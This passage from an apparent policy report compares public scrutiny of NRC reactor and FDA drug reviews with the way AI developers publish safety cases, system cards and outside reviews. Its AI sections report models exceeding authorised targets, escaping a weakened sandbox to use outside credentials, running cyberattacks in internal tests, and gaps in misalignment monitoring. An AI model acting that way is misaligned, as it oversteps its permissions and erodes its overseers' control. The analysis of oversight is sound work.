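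The public could still object to the July proposal before the NRC made it final. The staff planned to publish the full package the following week and take comments for 45 days, with a final rule near the end of the year. The committee's letter came out early enough for critics to quote it in their comments. Critics could read the committee's conclusions, but they knew little about what the staff had told committee members in private or what the members had already persuaded the staff to change.

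Deanna Zhang of the NRC told the meeting that the staff had revised a quality assurance proposal since last presenting it to the committee. The earlier text would have ended NRC oversight of certain suppliers, but the new text allowed inspections if serious problems arose. She seemed to attribute the new wording to the commissioners. An outsider can't tell whether the committee had also asked for it in a closed session.

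### What the public comments changed

When the public part of the July meeting began, the committee's vice chairman, Dave Petti, already had a draft letter, and many members had read it. He read it aloud after the public spoke. Comparing his draft with the final version is a small test of whether the speakers influenced the letter.

Under the proposed rule, companies would generally not have to analyse accidents expected less than once in a million years of operating a reactor. An existing method that the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors uses a cut-off of once in two million years. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry group, asked whether companies using that method could switch to the looser limit. A committee member told him that this was not a question-and-answer session and that he should submit a written comment.

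Petti warned in the draft that the rule and the existing method defined some terms differently, but did not mention the cut-offs. In the final letter, ACRS added that the two used different kinds of frequency and different cut-off values, which could cause confusion. Facemire's question may have prompted this addition, although members had also been discussing the limits and could have thought of it themselves.

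Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, had less visible success. He said the group had not had enough time to study such an extensive rule. He also objected to replacing common standards with case-by-case judgments and calculations of risk, which he thought would make it hard for the public to know how safe a plant had to be.

The draft already contained a milder version of that concern. It warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities, and that a new type of reactor might comply with rules written for older ones and still lack enough defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The final letter kept both points and still supported the rule "at a high level".

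The drafts also provide some evidence about candour. Petti's version referred to the "operational surprises" that had shaped the rules for older reactors, and to large uncertainties about new ones. The final letter used the blander phrases "operational experience" and "limited operational experience base". The committee softened its language but kept its request for clearer guidance on defence in depth, roughly as the congressional staff predicted in 1957. Outsiders can check this because the committee drafts its letters in open session.

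Members also asked valuable questions. One proposal would let plant owners change the computer models in their safety analyses without asking the NRC each time, if the NRC had approved their programme for testing the models. Robert Martin, a committee member, worried about code written by AI, which he said was often hard to read and could contain leftover sections that nobody had checked. The NRC's experience with reliable models came from code written by people, so it might be a poor guide to code written by AI.

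Kevin Heller of the NRC agreed that code of this kind deserved extra caution but said that AI was "still in its infancy", which was a weak answer in mid-2026. Another member, Craig Harrington, suggested that the NRC could address the problem when it approved each owner's testing programme. The committee's staff agreed to publish the transcript early so that anyone could respond to this exchange in a written comment. In a closed session, the same question might have helped the staff, but outside critics could not have used it.

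The committee also sought more flexibility, suggesting that the NRC consider letting the first plant of a new design use the simpler quality rules that the proposal had reserved for later copies. It warned that the NRC had written such a broad rule so quickly that parts of it might contradict each other, and it asked the staff to look for contradictions during the comment period. The specialists still had this worry after six months of private briefings, so outsiders could hardly have found all the contradictions in a few days.

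### The August rule on advisory committees

In August 2026 the NRC issued a separate rule on how its advisory committees operate. The agency described the changes as administrative and said they would align its procedures with new government-wide standards under FACA.

The rule exempts subcommittees from FACA's openness requirements if they report only to their parent committee. It did not cause the ACRS's closed sessions, which took place before the NRC issued it. But it shows how little legal protection the public has at this stage, since the ACRS can close subcommittee meetings as long as the full committee reviews the subcommittees' work before advising the NRC.

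For full committee meetings, the rule requires only seven days' notice, compared with 15 for an FDA committee. But it also recommends that the NRC post meeting materials when they become available or when the members receive them. Public Citizen spent years asking the FDA for this kind of simultaneous release. The rule says only that the NRC "should" do this, so critics may find the provision hard to enforce.

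Another change is that a company asking the NRC to withhold commercial information no longer has to explain what harm its release would do. The NRC based this on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that rejected the old test of "substantial competitive harm". The commissioners must still weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's right to understand the reasons for a decision. Critics will find it harder to argue for disclosure if the company has not said why secrecy matters.

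The rule also lets the NRC decide whether to take comments after issuing certain rules for which the law does not require them beforehand. Since 1985 the agency had required itself to take these comments, to give people "a chance to expose any errors or oversights". The NRC says it normally invites comments in advance, so the change should affect few rules, but for those rules outsiders could lose their only formal chance to object.

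The NRC (2026) published the rule on 11 August and accepted comments until 10 September. The rule would take effect on 26 October unless the NRC received significant adverse comments and withdrew it.

### The November rule on what the committee reviews

On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would write the committee's narrower role into the agency's regulations. In an article for investors, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) reports that the rule ends the committee's mandatory review of licence renewals, and counts 85 renewals that would benefit. He calls the review a bottleneck, which seems exaggerated given how much the committee had already shortened it.

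In the announcement carried by Newsroom America, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Halnon also supported the change, saying it reflected the committee's mission. His support is some evidence that the committee finds the rule acceptable, but he gave it in an announcement by the agency that appoints the committee's members.

The rule was not yet final in early December. The NRC used the direct final procedure, in which an agency publishes a finished rule that takes effect unless someone submits a significant adverse comment. The deadline for comments was 17 December.

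Under the NRC's August rule, a comment counts as a significant adverse comment if it opposes the rule and gives a reason serious enough to need a substantive reply. The NRC must then withdraw the rule and answer the comment before issuing a final version. A single well-argued objection can therefore stop the rule from taking effect automatically, which gives critics considerable power for a short time.

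Agencies are supposed to use this procedure for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. A rule about which safety questions an independent committee should examine does not fit that description well, because people in government and the nuclear industry have disagreed about this since the early 1960s.

### Who should choose what the committee reviews

No NRC rule can remove the committee's duty to review new power reactors, so several organisations want Congress to change the law. Most of them agree that the committee need not examine every copy of an approved design, but they disagree about who should choose which applications it reviews.

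In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let the commissioners decide. A year later the newly created NRC proposed leaving the choice to the committee. Congress adopted neither proposal.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which promotes advanced reactors, wants the commissioners to direct the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues. It also recommends merging full committee and subcommittee meetings that cover the same topics. This could save time without reducing openness if the open meeting is the one kept. Bowen and colleagues compare proposals from the government's Idaho National Laboratory and the Nuclear Energy Institute with several others.

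| Proposal | What the committee would review | Who would choose |
|---|---|---|
| AEC (1974) | Applications that the commissioners select | The commissioners |
| NRC (1975) | Applications that the committee selects | The committee |
| Nuclear Innovation Alliance | Novel and safety-significant issues | The commissioners |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Applications referred to the committee | Probably the commissioners |
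| Nuclear Energy Institute | All new reactors except those using an approved standard design | Congress, by changing the law |
| ACRS Reform Act (2024 bill) | Novel issues or significant safety concerns | The NRC, based on an assessment of risk |
| Bowen and colleagues | Whatever the committee considers worth reviewing | The committee |

The Idaho proposal would also remove, perhaps by accident, the requirement to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications, because that requirement is in section 182b, which the proposal would delete. FACA would still give the public a right to many of the committee's documents, but with more exceptions than section 182b allows. Congress could keep the publication requirement by moving it to another section.

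The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that the committee's reviews often duplicate the staff's work and put a heavy burden on companies "for low safety value". This argument is most persuasive for repeat designs. But NRC regulations already require the committee to concentrate on what differs between applications, such as the site, rather than re-examine a common design each time. The committee's recommendation about river explosions at Grand Gulf, for example, concerned the site and would have been just as relevant if the reactor had been a standard design.

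Bowen and colleagues have two main reasons for letting the committee choose. The commissioners have less technical knowledge than the committee, so they would probably rely on advice from NRC staff, who might prefer not to have outsiders examine their work. William Kennedy, General Electric's lawyer, made much the same argument in 1962.

Their other reason is political pressure on the commissioners. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress that they worry about being fired. An administration official also reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors whose designs the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, confirmed the remark to Congress but said that he had resisted it and that the agency would not rubber stamp designs. Commissioners under such pressure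 might find it easier not to refer a difficult application to the committee than to overrule its published advice.

The executive order makes this more serious because it calls for reducing the committee's work to the legal minimum, which now includes reviewing every new power reactor. If Congress deleted section 182b and left the choice to the commissioners, that minimum could fall to zero.

The best argument against letting the committee choose which applications to review is that it might review too many. Much of the burden of a review falls on applicants and NRC staff, and a committee has little reason to decide that its own work is unnecessary. Its record on renewals suggests that it can restrain itself, though it still held a meeting on each one. Congress could also tell it to concentrate on novel issues, as Bowen and colleagues suggest, while still letting it decide whether to review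 each application.

Their proposal would not protect the committee completely, because the commissioners would still appoint its members. A committee whose members shared the administration's views could itself decline to review difficult cases. This would be easier to notice if the committee had to promptly publish its reasons for declining a review and accept comments before the NRC issued the licence.

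## When AI developers publish their safety arguments

No US law requires an AI developer to get a licence before it releases a model, so nobody has to write the equivalent of an NRC safety evaluation. The company that built the model also writes the safety argument, judges it and decides whether to release. Outsiders can contest that decision in advance only if the company publishes its argument early, and the leading US developers rarely do.

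### Release dates and document dates

Developers usually publish a model's system card on the day they release the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. Anthropic also published its card for Claude Fable 5 on release day, in June.

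Google was slower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, published a six-page model card 22 days later, and published a fuller version on 28 April. The company told TechCrunch that the March version was an experimental release to gather feedback before the real launch. Google declared the model generally available in June, so by its own definition it published the card two months before launch. But people had been using the model since March, and any harm from it could have started then.

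Outside reviews tend to come later still. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, published its review of the testing behind OpenAI's gpt-oss 79 days after the model's release (METR, 2025). Its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came 35 days after that model's launch (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared 133 days after the release of Claude Mythos 5, which the risk report covers.

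Some outsiders do test models before release, and the developer publishes their results in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. These testers can raise a problem while the company is still deciding whether to release the model, but everyone else reads about it afterwards.

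The GPT-6 Astra card also shows what a few more days of review can reveal. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them, apparently the same test, related to the training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Readers need these qualifications to interpret a score of zero, but OpenAI supplied them after the rollout had begun.

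Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly analyses system cards at length, published his commentary on the GPT-6.2 card four days after the release (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It came too late to delay the release, but his speed suggests that independent readers could make some use of a short period of advance notice.

| Model | Release | Developer's safety document | Outside review or commentary |
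|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | 16 April 2025 | None published separately with the card |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | METR, 23 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | METR, 12 March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 7 April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, April 2026, on hacking ability |
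| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | METR, 20 October 2026, on misalignment |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026, to a limited set of organisations first | 3 September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, inside the card |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | November 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, December 2026, on a pre-release version |
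| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Mowshowitz, 21 November 2026 |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic came fairly close to disclosing its evidence before a decision. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card for it. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Critics therefore had nine weeks to study the evidence on Mythos Preview before Anthropic released Fable 5.

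Some of them used the time well. In April, the UK AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Anthropic had justified the restriction by citing a leap in hacking ability, and Epoch's distinction between exploiting flaws and finding them helps show which part of that leap was real.

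But the April documents argued for holding a model back, while the June decision depended on the argument that new safeguards made a model of this kind safe enough for the public. Fable 5 has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, but outsiders couldn't learn how well they worked until Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of release. The card runs to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Similarly, the FDA let outsiders criticise one argument for aducanumab and then approved the drug on another.

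No feature of the June release is easy to trace to an outside critic. Anthropic itself had raised the main objection in April and would have needed safeguards against hacking even if nobody had read the card.

More visible changes came in the three days after the release. On 11 June Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that a previous edition had described the "initial version" of its safeguards on frontier LLM development, which suggests that the company had already revised them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, and access returned on 1 July. The withdrawal shows that a release can be reversed, but in this case it took a government with legal power over the company, and the department did not have to win a public argument first.

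### Private advice on gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or retrain it. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm and that it would have no way to revoke access. Such a release cannot be undone, so an objection had to come beforehand to have any chance of stopping it.

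Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI privately asked outside reviewers to criticize its safety testing. Its researchers had retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker's version might be and whether it would reach "High" capability, a danger level defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI asked the reviewers to assess its methods and results rather than repeat the work independently, which would have taken a lot of resources.

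The reviewers received a draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on an older model, o4-mini. They also questioned the paper's authors for an hour. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, a decision OpenAI could not undo.

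The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency, and explained why it declined the other three high-urgency ones.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Define the money, expertise and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Adopted; added to the paper, with cost estimates left for later |
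| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Adopted; added training data and built a similar test from unpublished procedures |
| Show how scores improve with more attempts | Adopted; added charts for biology and hacking |
| Separate refusals to answer from inability to answer | Adopted; reported both, before and after retraining |
| Give the model several attempts and keep the best one, across all tests | Declined; had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
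| Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly | Declined; considered the test a unique safety signal |
| Measure how far an open model could answer what closed models refuse | Declined; closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would show little |

The dispute about ProtocolQA mattered because earlier models were close to the threshold. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. By keeping the test on which the models looked least dangerous, OpenAI also made it easier to conclude that gpt-oss was below the threshold. But the new test, which scientists wrote from procedures they had used in their own laboratories, supported the same conclusion. Every model scored below the 80th percentile of the experts on it.

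METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference may be METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has High capability, which OpenAI met only in part. OpenAI first answered that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had internal thresholds set in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This gap matters more than the tally suggests, because nobody outside the company can check whether a model has crossed a threshold without knowing what the threshold is.

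The public could not read any of this until 5 August 2025, when the models were already available to download. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval, so it did not publish until October. METR changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the early draft of the paper and the published version because the company treats drafts as confidential. Anyone can compare the NRC's draft and final safety evaluations for a reactor.

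The gpt-oss review is good evidence that outsiders can improve a safety argument if they see it early. OpenAI ran new tests and corrected old ones because of the reviewers, but their advice had no visible effect on whether it released the models. The review provides no evidence about public disclosure.

### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models at once and follow their own schedule. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and assessed models that the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic released METR's review alongside it.

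Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is much closer to a safety case than a system card is. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims and the arguments for them. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment were present. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

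Anthropic published the report on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In the report, Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff already used Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data.

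Anthropic published the report after deciding to use Model 2 inside the company but before any announced public release. Outsiders therefore had a rare chance to read part of a safety argument about a model they could not yet use. But they knew little about the model, and Anthropic had redacted the public version of the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. But they disagreed with Anthropic about why, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That makes their agreement temporary, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

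They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This criticism is more serious than a disagreement about the rating, because readers learn very little from the rating if the company would probably have given a more dangerous model the same one.

Part of METR's assessment depended on material that the public could not see. Examples that Anthropic had cut from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's blog post published the day after the report, noted Anthropic's admission that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, had left a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. It also pointed out that the specific weaknesses in monitoring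 were described only in the unredacted version, so the commentator could not judge how serious they were.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions.

The review did not clearly change any release. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had already followed the July models with Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed 20 days after the review, and Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

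The newer model behaved better in one relevant test. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The improvement probably wasn't due to METR, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on the new model before 20 October. Anthropic had also announced better access for independent evaluators, but it did so before METR published the review.

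METR's earlier reviews had a clearer connection to changes in Anthropic's documents. In early 2026 METR assessed two versions of the company's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a second that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version. METR (2026) followed a similar process in May for Anthropic's February report on automated research. The sequence suggests METR's comments led to at least some of the revisions. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before METR finished its first review, so the revisions improved the explanation of a decision the company had already made.

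METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is a sensible reason, but nobody had that evidence on release day, so the review cannot settle whether Anthropic had enough evidence at launch.

### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

In November 2026 METR published two more assessments of Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is a doubling of the pace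 of progress compared with the rate before AI began to help. Anthropic had said in its August report that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident about this than before.

An FDA committee would discuss this sort of disagreement in public, with both sides' summaries of the data in front of it. Outsiders can follow very little of this one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

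Anthropic's reason is good. An account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would increase the risk being assessed. Trade secrets are an easier problem for the FDA, because a rival that learns how to make a drug does not make the original drug more dangerous.

METR obtained the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the argument has gaps, but they still have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see.

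The terms have varied considerably between reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, and none had the right to approve the industry-wide report.

| METR's subject | What METR worked from | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of gpt-oss (October 2025) | A draft paper, training details and test transcripts | OpenAI had to approve the text and had one reference removed |
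| AI agents inside four companies (February to March 2026) | Information from the four participating companies | No company could veto the industry-wide report |
| Misalignment at Anthropic (October 2026) | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Automated research at Anthropic (November 2026) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

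METR learned much more in November than in October but could publish a smaller share of it. Two reviews on different subjects cannot establish a general rule, but companies may well show a reviewer more if they can control what it publishes. The interests of the reviewer and its readers would then conflict somewhat.

### What the law requires

AI disclosure laws differ in who receives the information and when. A regulator that sees a safety argument early can act on it, but early disclosure doesn't help other critics if the regulator keeps the argument private.

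California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security but must describe what they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

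SB 53 makes the industry's usual practice a legal duty. A company can comply by publishing a system card on release day, so the law gives critics no time to respond before the decision. But it would make a delay like Google's in 2025 harder to justify. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but it would have trouble explaining why an evaluation required releasing the model to the general public.

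SB 53 treats internal use differently, requiring the larger developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office could therefore learn about a model like Model 2 before the public did, but the act gives it no power to stop the company from using the model.

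New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Its publication rules will require little more of a company that already complies with SB 53.

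The European Union relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the European market, though the code allows a short delay in some cases.

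Under the code, a developer publishes a summary of this report only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office may therefore get a much fuller argument than the public. But the developer can decide to release the model before even the AI Office has seen the finished report.

Only the US framework of June 2026 provides for access well before a release. President Trump's executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days in advance. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. It cited the forced withdrawal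 of Anthropic's two models and the limited initial release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government had requested.

| Rule | What a government body receives | What the public receives | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | A transparency report at or before deployment | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Publication duties similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
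| EU code of practice | A full model report by the time of market release | A summary, only where necessary for systemic risk | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying law |
| US framework | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | No publication requirement that the government has disclosed | Voluntary in form |

Thirty days would be a long time by the FDA's standards, and officials who have the model can run their own tests, which readers of a briefing document can't do. But the arrangement resembles the AEC's in the summer of 1956, when PRDC could read the committee's doubts about its reactor but the governor of Michigan could not. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials ask a developer to strengthen its safeguards before a release, outsiders will probably learn of the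 request only if the developer mentions it.

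## Proposals and objections: publishing AI safety cases before deployment

Most proposals for reviewing AI safety arguments before release would show the arguments only to a regulator or a chosen expert, much as the US framework does. Few would let the public read and respond to them while the developer could still change its decision.

### Early proposals

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described a process that industries such as nuclear power already use. The developer writes a safety case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. They argued that writing out each step of the argument makes mistakes easier to find, which is particularly useful because AI risk assessment is so new. They also suggested that a third party could write a "risk case" against the system,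 so that a regulator would read more than the developer's side. The risk case would serve roughly the same purpose as the FDA staff's critique of a drug.

Buhl and colleagues advised developers to share safety cases with governments, but only to consider sharing redacted versions with the public. They acknowledged that because safety cases are long, technical and partly secret, outsiders might struggle to tell whether a regulator was reviewing them properly. They also proposed provisional review bodies that would only give advice at first and might later gain the power to decide. Such a body would resemble an advisory committee, although Buhl and colleagues did not mention open meetings.

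Others wanted a regulator that could refuse permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) based its scheme on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission even to train a model above a certain computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought FDA-style approval, applied simplistically, would be a poor fit for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain.

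Leading scientists had also called for safety cases before deployment, but in January 2025 *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that AI companies had yet to publish one. That month, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argued that companies should disclose information much earlier, stating before they trained a model which capabilities and risk thresholds they expected it to reach. Outsiders can't test these predictions until the model exists, but they can then compare them with the results and ask the company to explain any surprises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focused instead on release, suggesting that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise risky models on the basis of independent tests.

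### Two company plans from June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for US regulation in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the plan and comments on each provision. Anthropic (2026) set out its plan in its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI.

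| | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | CAISI, before public release | A qualified independent evaluator, at regular intervals |
| What the public reads | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | A system card at release, a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator's review of that report |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody; CAISI only recommends changes | Possibly a government agency or a court, under options left to lawmakers |
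| What happens if the reviewer runs out of time | The developer may release the model without penalty | The agency could treat it as a violation |

Neither plan includes a public comment period before release. OpenAI's plan comes closer to the reactor procedure because the developer would have to explain how it responded to CAISI's findings. But the plan sets no deadline for this, so a company could publish the findings and its response on release day.

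Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's plan for letting a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The review would then have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems clearly better. She also points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, and that the plan omits the public notice and comment that federal agencies normally need for binding rules. Public comment on the methods would be valuable even without comment on each model, because critics could dispute a weak test before several companies relied on it.

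Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. But Anthropic's position on timing has barely changed. In July 2025 it proposed that developers publish a system card at the time of deployment, and its 2026 plan keeps that proposal.

The 2026 plan sets a demanding standard for disclosure in risk reports. A reader of the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen all the company's information. Anthropic's reports don't yet clearly meet this standard, since the examples withheld from its August report made METR think worse of Anthropic's monitoring.

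According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Union's code of practice requires a developer's safety framework to describe whether, and through what process, input from outsiders, including governments, affects the developer's decision to proceed with a model. A company that gives outsiders no role in that decision could apparently comply by saying so in its framework.

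### Where the comparison with drugs and reactors fails

The drug and reactor procedures depend on five conditions that AI releases meet only in part.

| Condition | New drug or reactor | Public release of an AI model | First use inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can identify the decision | Yes, an approval or a licence | Usually, though some releases happen in stages | Rarely |
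| Someone other than the developer decides | Yes, the FDA or NRC | No | No |
| The product and evidence hold still during review | Mostly | Often for only a few weeks | Often not, because the developer may still be changing the model |
| Qualified critics can use the documents in time | Some can | Some can comment quickly, but a full review takes longer | Critics rarely have any documents |
| The decision-maker must answer | NRC staff answer the ACRS; the FDA need not answer speakers | No | No |

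A public release is easy to identify because it has a date and an announcement, but the decision that creates the risk may come earlier, as it did with Anthropic's Model 2. A review tied to public release would have missed the period of internal use, when the model could have caused harm inside the company or been stolen. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use as a way companies could evade a regulator, which is one reason it proposes starting supervision before training.

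In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. Periodic assessment would cover internal use, but a report that appears every six months may not be tied to any decision. Critics could show that its argument was wrong, and the company might still have nothing specific to stop. A developer could fix this by treating the first widespread internal use of a more capable model as a decision with its own published argument.

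**A separate decision-maker.** An AI company both argues that its model is safe, as PRDC did for its reactor, and decides whether to approve it, as the AEC did. A critic at an FDA meeting can hope to persuade committee members who have not yet voted, but a critic of an AI company's safety case has to persuade the organisation that built the model, wrote the argument for it and will earn money from it. Tetlock and colleagues' experiments suggest that people in this position will mostly look for reasons they were right.

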